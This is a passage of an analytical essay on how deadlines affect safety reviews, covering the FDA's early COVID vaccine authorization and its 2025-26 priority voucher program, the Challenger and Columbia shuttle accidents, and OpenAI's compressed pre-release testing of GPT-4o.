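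Authorizing a vaccine three weeks earlier can save many lives in a pandemic. As an illustration, suppose that an earlier authorization had protected a million nursing-home residents three weeks sooner, and that one in 200 of them would otherwise have died of COVID-19 in that time. If the vaccine prevented 90% of those deaths, the earlier authorization would have saved 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 4,500 lives.

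Pfizer, however, had far too few doses to do this on schedule. In November 2020 it halved its worldwide target for the year from 100 million doses to 50 million. An NPR analysis published by Michigan Public (2021) found that Pfizer did not finish delivering the American doses projected for November 27 until mid-January. With 100,000 residents protected early instead of a million, the same calculation gives 450 lives. The actual number depends on how many doses were in freezers in late November and how quickly nursing homes could have used them.

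The two-month wait gave the FDA a better chance of spotting delayed side effects, most of which appear within two months of vaccination. The FDA also learned whether protection lasted. Pfizer's first analysis counted cases from only seven days after the second dose, and antibodies peak at about two weeks, so an early result could have made a vaccine that wore off quickly look better than it was. Marks called the two months "reasonably aggressive, but not too conservative".

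The wait could not reveal rare problems. About 43,500 people had joined the trial, and roughly half got the vaccine. With a median follow-up of two months, about 10,900 vaccinated people would have been followed for at least that long. If a side effect never appears among *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). For 10,900 people, that is about one in 3,600.

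The mRNA vaccines caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in roughly one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 of the teenage boys and young men who received them. It usually starts within days of the second dose, so following the same trial volunteers for longer would not have revealed it. Doctors found it only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

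## The FDA's one-to-two-month reviews of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a program under which it would decide on selected drugs within one to two months of the final application, instead of the usual 10 to 12. Drugmakers would qualify by supporting "U.S. national interests", and the commissioner, Marty Makary, would choose among them.

The new deadlines are informal, because Congress did not create the program and the FDA loses no fees if it misses them. But they are very public, because the head of the agency had promised them to particular companies.

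### What a voucher offered

The program began with four priorities: dealing with a health crisis, developing innovative cures, meeting unmet health needs and making more drugs in the United States. In July the agency added a fifth, affordability, which Makary had mentioned in a television interview, according to FDA Law Blog's *And We're Off*. One example was a company that lowered its American prices in line with President Trump's "most favored nation" policy, which ties them to prices in other rich countries.

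A company could apply for a voucher with a 350-word statement, or the FDA's review divisions could nominate a drug. The Associated Press reported in January 2026 that senior officials had also begun contacting companies directly, and that staff did not know how to formally award a voucher to a company that had not asked for one. The FDA had said it would choose up to five drugmakers in the first year, according to RAPS's *Questions remain as FDA opens submissions for new priority voucher program*, but by May 2026 it had awarded 22 vouchers.

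The promised saving was smaller for drugs that already qualified for a priority review. For those, Reuters put it at four to six months.

The FDA planned to save time partly by starting earlier. A company had to submit the manufacturing section and a draft label at least 60 days before the rest of its application. Experts from different offices would then review the file at the same time and meet for a day to discuss it, like doctors on a hospital "tumor board" planning a cancer patient's treatment.

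FDA's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a slide presentation for staff, sets out a timetable of 104 to 141 days: 60 days for the early material, 14 to 21 days to check that the application is complete, and 30 to 60 days for the review. The "one to two months" covers only the review.

The check for completeness normally takes 60 days. Executives at Eli Lilly, which was seeking approval for a weight-loss pill, initially expected a decision within two months, which left no time for the check. Lilly then pushed for a one-week check, and it and the FDA settled on two weeks, according to the Associated Press. Some of the work may have moved into the 60 days beforehand, so staff did not necessarily review less in total.

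### The council of senior officials

The director of an FDA drug office ordinarily approves a drug after consulting the scientists who reviewed it. A voucher drug also goes before a council of mostly senior officials, including the principal deputy commissioner, the chief medical officer and the heads of the drug and biologics centers.

*Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), an FDA staff manual, describes the procedure. The commissioner chairs the council but does not vote on whether a drug is approvable. After the reviewers present their preliminary recommendation, the council votes on whether the balance of benefit and risk is favorable, uncertain, unfavorable or impossible to determine. The head of the relevant center considers both views and makes another recommendation. According to the slides, neither the council's nor the center head's recommendation is binding,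 and the goal is for the reviewers' own office or division director to sign the decision, although superiors can overrule it.

People familiar with the process, however, told the Associated Press that the council's vote decided the matter and that staff reviewers had no vote. The practice may have changed. The current manual took effect on January 15, 2026, and the slides, which give the review divisions' nominees a vote, date from February. By mid-January the FDA had already chosen 18 drugs and approved one.

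George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, and Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, reportedly declined to sign approvals under the program because they doubted its legality. Brenner had said when the program began that it would work without "cutting any corners on safety". Both officials' reported doubts were about legal authority, so they are not evidence that the reviews were unsafe. Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under George W. Bush, thinks the law gives a commissioner broad discretion to reorganize reviews.

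The timetable leaves the council little time to find a problem. It meets one to two weeks before the target date, and the reviewers submit their background papers as little as three days before the meeting. Reviewers can request an extension at any stage, but they need permission from an official such as the deputy chief medical officer. Under the same manual, that officer can also select the drugs and vote on the council.

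### Two drugs that missed their dates

The FDA announced the first nine vouchers on October 16, 2025. One went to bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful, and another to Tzield, a diabetes drug from the French company Sanofi.

Bitopertin's reviewers questioned whether patients' pain-free time in the sun, only a secondary goal of the trials, was a statistically solid measure of the drug's effect. They also considered whether a change in the patients' blood chemistry could justify approval instead. Other staff were checking whether people might abuse the drug. According to internal documents seen by Reuters, the FDA extended the review by two weeks, to February 10. It then rejected the drug, about four months after awarding the voucher. Disc's chief executive had said the data showed a solid safety profile and several medical benefits.

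It is hard to say how much the reviewers could learn in a two-week extension, but the rejection shows that a voucher did not guarantee approval.

Tzield was already on sale to delay type 1 diabetes. Sanofi wanted to offer it to people who had reached stage 3, when the disease is fully developed. Reviewers had planned a decision for November 21, 2025, but held the review up for more than a month because of reports of a seizure, a blood clot and a death. According to one internal document, the delay was due to a death that the agency considered related to the treatment.

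By January, the FDA had also postponed decisions on Lilly's pill and a lung cancer drug. At least seven voucher drugs had begun their reviews by then, so up to four in seven were late. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of health policy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that the agency's willingness to hold back was "a very good sign".

The later delay to Tzield had a different cause. By spring, FDA staff wanted to approve the drug for patients aged eight and over, but Tracy Beth Høeg, a political appointee who was acting head of the drug center, disagreed, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*, which relied on reporting by the medical news site STAT. The FDA missed another goal date, April 21, STAT reported in *Sanofi asks to pull diabetes drug out of FDA voucher program*. Sanofi, which had never applied for the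 voucher, asked to leave the program.

The FDA approved Tzield for stage 3 in June, after the drug had left the program. By then Høeg no longer ran the drug center, and the agency had dropped a planned meeting of outside advisers. Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi, once on FDA course for speedy approval, gains late expansion* quotes a Sanofi spokesperson as saying that "all outstanding questions were clarified".

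Career reviewers therefore missed the promised date for both drugs, but a political appointee apparently caused at least part of Tzield's delay. Critics of the program had mostly feared the opposite, that appointees would push drugs through. Høeg may have been right to hesitate about a drug whose file included a death, and a meeting of outside advisers would have been a good way to find out.

### How quickly the approvals came

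The table shows the time from voucher to approval for the nine approvals the FDA lists through July 2026. The dates come from the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* and from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group that opposes the program.

| Drug | Use | Voucher announced | Approval announced | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | Oct 16, 2025 | Dec 9, 2025 | 54 |
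| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | Nov 6, 2025 | Feb 26, 2026 | 112 |
| Tecvayli combination | Multiple myeloma | Dec 15, 2025 | Mar 5, 2026 | 80 |
| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | Nov 6, 2025 | Mar 19, 2026 | 133 |
| Foundayo (Lilly's pill) | Obesity | Nov 6, 2025 | Apr 1, 2026 | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | Oct 16, 2025 | Apr 23, 2026 | 189 |
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | May 5, 2026 | May 8, 2026 | 3 |
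| Casgevy | Sickle cell disease in young children | Nov 6, 2025 | Jul 1, 2026 | 237 |
| Lipfendra | High cholesterol | Dec 19, 2025 | Jul 17, 2026 | 210 |

Only two of the nine approvals came within 60 days of the voucher, and the median was 133 days. These gaps are measured from the voucher rather than the application, and a company may wait up to two years to apply, so a long gap in the table doesn't prove that the FDA missed its target. Bizengri's gap was short, but its review must have been nearly finished when the voucher arrived, so the voucher can hardly have sped it up.

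*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by November the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 voucher drugs, five of them after Makary resigned in May, and that it had approved several at least eight months faster than usual. The comparison is presumably with standard reviews, since an entire priority review normally takes about eight months.

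The 12 approvals probably include Tzield. Of the other drugs, nine were still awaiting a decision and one, bitopertin, had been rejected, so Tzield, which was approved in June, can only be among the 12. If so, the program's total includes a drug that had left the program.

### Who was given speed

Critics charge that the White House used vouchers to reward companies that agreed to cut their prices. Makary publicly linked the vouchers to prices when the FDA announced six more on November 6, 2025, saying they went to products whose makers had "agreed to increase affordability", moved manufacturing to the United States or addressed an unmet need (FDA (2025)).

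That batch included obesity drugs from Lilly and Novo Nordisk. The White House had just negotiated lower prices with both companies. Several people involved told the Associated Press that FDA staff had to scramble to vet the vouchers in time for Trump's news conference on the deal. The date of the news conference evidently hurried the award of the vouchers, but the approvals came more than four months later.

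Other awards came on the same day as the president's announcements or soon after. On October 16, 2025, the FDA awarded its first vouchers, and Trump celebrated the one for the fertility drug Pergoveris at a news conference, saying it would bring down costs. On April 18, 2026, he ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs. Six days later it awarded three, two for psilocybin and one for methylone.

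CSPI found that 10 of the 22 vouchers went to companies with White House price deals, but it didn't date the deals, so the count doesn't show whether a deal or a voucher came first. Company size may also explain some of the overlap, since large companies were more likely to have both a price deal and a drug ready for review. The Lilly and Novo Nordisk case is stronger evidence because it comes from people who took part.

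CSPI also searched the FDA's press releases and podcasts for the reason behind each award and could not find one for 13 of the 22 drugs. It argues that considering drug prices is outside the FDA's role when it reviews a drug, and quotes the agency's statement that it has "no statutory authority to investigate or control" them.

Officially, a voucher affects only how soon the FDA decides. According to the staff manual, receiving one does not change the chance of approval, and the slides for staff repeat this in capital letters. Andrew Nixon, a health department spokesman, told the Associated Press that a senior committee evaluated the submissions and that the program prioritized "gold standard scientific review".

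Speeding up one company's review can delay another's. The drug center had lost 20% of its staff in a year. CSPI cites a STAT report that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still needed more time. Other companies' skin drugs presumably waited in the meantime. That delay would be a harm of choosing drugs for political reasons, even if every review was sound and nobody lowered the standard for approval.

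### Whether the standard fell

The most direct evidence that it did concerns Lilly's pill. A person involved told the Associated Press that the application seemed to lack important data about the drug's chemistry, but that staff were under pressure to keep it moving. When reviewers objected, a senior official reportedly said that they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Nixon would not discuss the details. The FDA approved the pill more than two months after that report, so Lilly had time to supply any missing data.

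CSPI also cites research by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim, who found that drugs approved through the FDA's older expedited routes between 1997 and 2014 had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. Those routes mostly serve patients with serious illnesses, for whom the agency accepts riskier drugs, so the difference may have little to do with the speed of review. The older routes also didn't promise a decision in one or two months.

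It is much too early to measure harm from the voucher reviews, because safety problems usually take years to emerge and the oldest voucher approval is a year old.

The group will also be too small to give a clear answer. If a third of the voucher drugs eventually had a safety event, roughly the rate in the study by Downing and colleagues, four of the 12 would have one. At least eight would need to have one for the probability of seeing that many by chance to fall below 5%. If hurried reviews had raised the true risk from a third to a half, there would be only about a one-in-five chance of seeing eight or more.

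The choice of drugs makes the problem worse, and this time it would hide harm. FDA staff chose some of the early drugs because they could vet them quickly, according to the Associated Press. The first four approvals included no entirely new molecule. Augmentin XR is a familiar antibiotic, and the Wegovy approval was for a higher dose of a drug already on sale. These drugs should cause fewer unexpected safety problems than average, so a clean record would be weak evidence that two months is enough to review a new molecule.

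### The arguments over speed

Makary argued that much of an ordinary review is spent waiting. Companies can submit most of an application before the last trial ends, and a question that takes weeks to pass between offices can be settled in minutes in a meeting. If he is right, the FDA can reach the same decision sooner, and patients can get approved drugs earlier.

The benefit of a faster review depends on the disease. Revolution Medicines had a voucher for daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug, and many patients with that cancer cannot wait eight months, while people with high cholesterol usually can. A cholesterol pill such as Lipfendra may also go to millions of fairly healthy people, so a danger that reviewers miss can hurt many of them. Speed is therefore easier to justify for daraxonrasib than for Lipfendra, but the program set the same target for both.

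Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, does not believe the FDA can do its usual detailed review in one or two months. He told the Associated Press that the idea "does not have scientific precedent" and that the agency lacks the resources. He also objected to giving senior officials power held by scientists "immersed in the data". To match a six-month review in two months, a team has to learn three times as much each week. Early submissions and concurrent work help, but the FDA had fewer people to do the work.

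Richard Pazdur, who worked at the FDA for 26 years and briefly ran its drug center in 2025, called the emphasis on speed "sophomoric" in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026). He wanted the agency to look for steps it could make more efficient instead of promising reviews within a set number of months. His criticism matters more because he led the FDA's cancer center, and the voucher process borrows from its system for reading trial results as they come in.

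Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the one-to-two-month timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

The approval of daraxonrasib supports Pazdur. The FDA approved the drug after Makary left, without the council, on a timeline typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under the existing system. CSPI found that at least nine of the 22 voucher drugs were already in another expedited or special program. Fernandez Lynch, who had welcomed the delays in January, later called the vouchers "the worst of both worlds" because they risked political influence for a possibly small practical benefit (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*).

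### The program in late 2026

On November 12, 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program. According to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?*, the report relied on six sources and internal documents. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary's departure, and the council had become inactive. One source said FDA leaders had told companies they could still apply but their applications would not advance. Career scientists were again setting the timelines for the nine remaining drugs.

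Emily Hilliard, a health department spokeswoman, said that the pilot was ongoing and that the FDA was using comments from a public hearing in June to refine it. Rich Danker, a former assistant health secretary, said the department was quietly phasing it out. These accounts could both be true, since a program can stay officially open while nobody acts on the applications.

Makary's successor could revive or end the program, but there is no longer a nominee. The White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination in mid-November after she lost support in the Senate over vaccines, abortion drugs and flavored vapes. BioPharma Dive's *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (2026) predicts that a Congress controlled by Democrats will now decide on the next commissioner. The acting commissioner is Brenner, who reportedly refused to sign the program's approvals.

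## Space shuttle launches and dated targets

After NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, official investigators read the agency's internal documents and questioned the managers who had judged the flights safe. They found that NASA had been under schedule pressure before both accidents. Before Challenger, it was trying to fly more often each year, and before Columbia, it was trying to meet a target date of February 19, 2004.

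### The warning about the O-rings

Two solid rocket boosters helped launch each shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built them in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. From December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed.

On January 27, 1986, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −5°C) for about 11 hours. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

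The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reconstructed that evening's teleconference between Thiokol and NASA. Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, the engineers had seen the worst leak of soot past the first ring. But soot had also leaked on a flight that launched at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

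George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the commission that he might have used some of those words. He said his point was that Thiokol wanted a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

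This remark is the most direct evidence that the schedule was a factor in the argument. Delaying one launch would have disrupted the schedule little, and Thiokol had at first suggested that afternoon waiting only until noon or later. A permanent minimum of 53°F would have been far more disruptive, because NASA had scheduled 15 flights for 1986 and could not easily avoid launching on cold days.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers rejoined the call and recommended launching, saying the evidence about temperature was inconclusive.

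Lund later explained that NASA had always required Thiokol to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove this because the O-rings had never completely failed in flight. NASA could therefore get the answer that suited its schedule without lowering any written standard.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer", but Mason testified that the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him. The officials who made the final launch decision never learned of Thiokol's objection. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if those officials had known. Challenger took off at 36°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

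### The pressure to fly more often

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which meant flying it often. One early plan called for a mission a week, and in 1985 the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA flew nine in 1985. The Rogers Commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 planned for 1986.

The flight rate strained both the supply of spare parts and crew training. NASA was so short of spares that 45 of the about 300 parts required for Challenger's last flight came from other shuttles. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that crews were running out of time to train, and that somebody would soon have had to postpone a launch for lack of training time, which had never happened before.

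Managers also had less time to learn from one flight before approving the next. They held Challenger's main readiness review on January 15, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and reported more O-ring erosion. If the review had been a week later, senior officials could have seen this result. It might not have changed their decision, since NASA had already accepted similar damage on earlier flights.

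The commission wrote that the pressure to meet commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns", but it did not claim that the flight rate caused the decision to launch.

The evidence that a launch date affected safety decisions is stronger and more specific for two missions that never flew as planned than for the Challenger launch. NASA intended to send the Galileo and Ulysses spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986, and missing that alignment of the planets would have meant waiting another year. Both needed Centaur, a booster with highly volatile fuel. Engineers planned safety improvements for a military version of Centaur, but in the rush to launch, NASA did not approve them for the first two boosters. After the Challenger accident, when the May date no longer mattered, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add them. The accident had also made everyone more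 cautious, which probably explains part of the change.

### The State of the Union rumor

President Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address on the evening of January 28, and some people have suspected ever since that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit by then. American Heritage's *Did The White House Trigger The Challenger Catastrophe?* suggests that the shuttle may have been meant as a dramatic background for the speech. It adds that nobody has disclosed what last-minute messages the White House may have sent NASA, but this is speculation, and there may have been no such messages.

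The commission investigated a rumor that NASA had planned a live link between the crew and the address. Everyone who would have worked on such a link denied that there was a plan. NASA also did not schedule such broadcasts until at least 48 hours after a launch, to give the crew time to adjust, so a link on the evening of a morning launch would have been far too early. The key decision-makers all testified under oath that nobody outside NASA had pressed them to launch, and the commission found no evidence to the contrary.

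The witnesses had good reason to deny outside pressure, and Reagan had appointed the commission. But the rumor does not fit the events well. The White House would most likely have pressured NASA's senior officials, who did not know about the objection. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol overcame it, and they already had a flight schedule and a contract to worry about.

### Vaughan's objection

When Challenger was lost, the sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of an organization that had broken its own rules. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading NASA's records. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she argues that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct.

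Boosters had come back damaged for years. Each time, engineers found what looked like a local cause, ran tests and judged the risk acceptable. Most flights had no damage, so there was no obvious trend, and the amount of damage that seemed normal gradually grew. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. On the night before the launch, managers demanded numbers to support Thiokol's warning, as they did for every engineering claim. Vaughan found that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but not a catastrophe.

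Vaughan also argues that the managers broke no rules, even when they kept the dispute from their superiors. But Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, told the commission that the rules required managers to bring critical problems to him. Mulloy replied that the launch violated no existing limit and that his own level had resolved the matter. The disagreement is over whether the problem was still critical once Thiokol had changed its recommendation.

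Vaughan's account rules out a knowing gamble, but she writes that production pressure "played a critical role" and that it influenced engineers as well as managers, mostly without their noticing. They had kept flying with a seal they did not fully understand, partly because the tests they needed would have halted flights for a long time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, likewise wrote that when engineers cannot keep up with a launch schedule, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

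Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline for their warning to allow a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. In their hurry, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that undercut the argument. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature with booster damage for every previous launch and found a clear link. The engineers had the same data before the launch, and one more day might have let them make a convincing case, although Vaughan says that nobody thought of making that comparison.

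If Vaughan is right, the models of FDA deadlines poorly describe the night before the Challenger launch. In those models, a reviewer weighs the harm of waiting against the value of another check. On her account, years of pressure to avoid delay had already changed what NASA engineers considered safe, so removing the deadline that night would not have undone most of the pressure's effect.

### February 19, 2004

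By 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to prove to the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The new plan centered on launching Node 2, a module that would complete the core of the station's American section, on February 19, 2004. If NASA missed the date, it risked losing political support for expanding the station further. Sean O'Keefe had proposed the plan as a White House budget official and then became the head of NASA.

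The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the date was realistic at first. It came from a cost-saving plan for four station flights a year, and managers assumed they could move it if necessary. In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded the whole shuttle fleet and delayed flights. NASA kept the final date, which left it with 10 flights to launch in less than 16 months.

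Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the February 2004 target date for launching Node 2. In monthly briefings for O'Keefe, typically more than half the slides were about how many spare days remained before the launch. To gain days, managers planned work over the winter holidays, arranged a third shift, and reduced or postponed some tests. In December 2002 they told O'Keefe that Node 2 would most likely launch between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but they kept the February target.

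One employee told the board that February 19 "just seemed like an arbitrary date". Another did not know whether missing it would mean the end of NASA.

### The foam strike before Columbia

Insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank since the first flight. In October 2002, a piece about a foot long came off a ramp on Atlantis's tank and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required someone to solve the problem, or show that it was not dangerous, before the next launch.

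NASA had classified all three earlier known losses of foam from the external tank's bipod ramp as in-flight anomalies. After the October 2002 loss, managers only asked for a report by December 5, although the next launch was due on November 10. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. NASA would therefore fly twice before learning why the foam had come off.

At the readiness review on October 31, managers accepted a case for flying that included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of the foam staying on at 99%. The board later counted seven foam losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10% per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one more foam loss in the next two flights was 1 − 0.9² = 19%, compared with 2% using the safety office's figure.

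The board connected these decisions to Node 2 because delaying the next flight beyond early December would have made the February date impossible. But the delay would also have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond a 180-day limit flight surgeons had agreed to, so managers had a medical reason to hurry too.

NASA had also tolerated foam loss before it set the target date. Managers called foam damage an accepted risk in 1992. After a different kind of foam loss in 1997, NASA flew nine missions while the official anomaly was still open, so declaring an anomaly might not have stopped the launches in 2002 either. The target date may have made managers slightly more willing to keep flying despite foam loss.

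### Sixteen days in orbit

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the same ramp struck its left wing. Engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the program's leaders chose not to obtain any. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

Linda Ham chaired the team that managed the flight, and she was also preparing the next one, a mission to the station. The board found that most of her questions about the foam were about how it might affect that next launch. On January 21 she wrote to the shuttle program's manager that the rationale for flying after the October strike "was lousy then and still is".

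Her email shows that she knew the official reasons for thinking foam was not a serious danger were weak. This counts against a more innocent explanation of her questions. She may have already believed that foam could not seriously damage a shuttle, which would have left a delay to the next launch as her main worry. Her misplaced confidence would then have led her to focus on the schedule, rather than the other way around.

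### How firmly the board blamed the date

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. The board believed the workers. Both groups spoke after the accident and had reasons to slant their accounts, but NASA's slides and screensaver from before the accident support the workers' account.

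The board was much less certain that schedule pressure affected how managers handled the foam. It concluded that the date "may well have subtly influenced" their response to both strikes. A news report, *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003), went further and listed schedule pressure among the causes of the accident. According to an extract published by Spaceflight Now, the board did say it was "convinced" that management practices were as much a cause as the foam, but those practices included much more than pressure to meet the February date.

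The board also found the same normalization of deviance that Vaughan had found in the Challenger case. This is weaker confirmation than it appears because, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, Vaughan wrote most of one chapter of the board's report. The evidence about Node 2 is in a different chapter and comes largely from NASA's charts, emails and employees.

### What documents and statistics can each show

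A statistical study of launch dates would almost certainly have missed the schedule pressure on Columbia. Columbia flew 13 months before the target date of February 19, 2004, and was not going to the International Space Station. Launches did not cluster just before the target because the accident stopped them. Only the documents show how the date could matter so far in advance, through a postponed report and a manager whose next job was on the critical schedule.

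Investigators examined these two flights because they ended in disaster, so the documents cannot show how often such pressure does harm. NASA flew 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight and another 87 between the two accidents, and nobody has searched the records of those safe missions as thoroughly. Managers may have put off reports or overruled engineers before many of those flights and been lucky.

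The number of accidents is also too small for a useful comparison. If half of the first 113 flights had been under heavy schedule pressure, and pressure made no difference, there would still have been about a one in four chance of both accidents falling in that half. Studies of drug approvals include hundreds of products, most without serious problems, so they can at least estimate whether problems are more common near a deadline.

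## GPT-4o and the time given to testing AI models

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented a new model called GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Some OpenAI staff later told reporters that leaders had set the launch date and that safety testers had to fit their work into the limited time before it. No regulator had to approve the model, so OpenAI could decide for itself when to release it.

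### How a company clears a model for release

Developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. They often keep adjusting its behavior until shortly before release, so testers may spend most of their time on a checkpoint that differs from the one the public gets.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for a new version of a ChatGPT model. Automated tests score its mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees talk to it and judge whether its answers seem right ("vibe checks"). Safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly check whether a malicious user could use it to do direct harm. If the model may be among the world's most capable, staff also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and people inside and outside the company try to make it misbehave (red-teaming).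 Finally, a small number of users try the new version.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may then release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The company publishes its test results in a system card.

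Some companies also let outsiders test a model before release. The main outside testers are METR and Apollo Research, two independent research organizations, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the cases below, the testers gave their findings to the company, which decided whether to release the model.

OpenAI now applies such checks during research and while only employees are using a model, as well as at release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. The process was much newer in May 2024, when the framework had four risk levels and OpenAI had promised not to release anything rated above "medium". GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the rules.

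### One week of tests

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch before testing began.

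A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests for catastrophic risks, gave the Post a more favorable account. He had realized in April that time would be tight. His team rehearsed the tests for a few weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results. The tests took one week, which he said was enough to complete them, although the timing had been "squeezed".

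He had also agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution because it let the company act on a bad result without cancelling the event. It would have helped less if the testers had not finished, because no one would have had a reason to switch.

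The rehearsals show how a fixed launch date shortens testing even if nobody decides to cut it. Testing comes last, so every earlier delay leaves less time for it. If a company plans three weeks of tests and the final version arrives two weeks late, the testers have one week left.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. There is some support for this in the system card, according to which outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. The single week therefore refers only to the tests for catastrophic risks.

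Even while defending the company, the preparedness representative said that this was "just not the best way to do it", which is better evidence of haste than the complaints of unnamed critics. But the remark is not evidence that approving GPT-4o was wrong. Employees had expected it to pass, and they might well have approved it after a month of tests too.

### Google's conference

The Post did not report why OpenAI's leaders chose that date. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that they chose it largely because of Google. Their sources said that OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features at its I/O conference on May 14 and wanted to draw attention away from them.

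One source told Fortune that the safety teams had nine days, worked more than 20 hours a day, and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety staff asked, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. If this account is accurate, it is the best evidence that the event date mattered, because she had sometimes granted similar requests before.

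OpenAI denied the account and said that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with what its representative admitted to the Post. If readiness alone had set the date, OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a week or two instead of compressing the testing schedule.

However, the claim about Google rests on anonymous testimony. Neither article quotes an internal document explaining why OpenAI chose May 13, and the coincidence of dates proves little by itself. If, for example, OpenAI's rivals made 30 major announcements a year, scattered at random over 260 working days, a launch on a randomly chosen day would have about a 29% chance of falling within one working day of at least one of them (1 − (1 − 3/260)³⁰ = 0.29).

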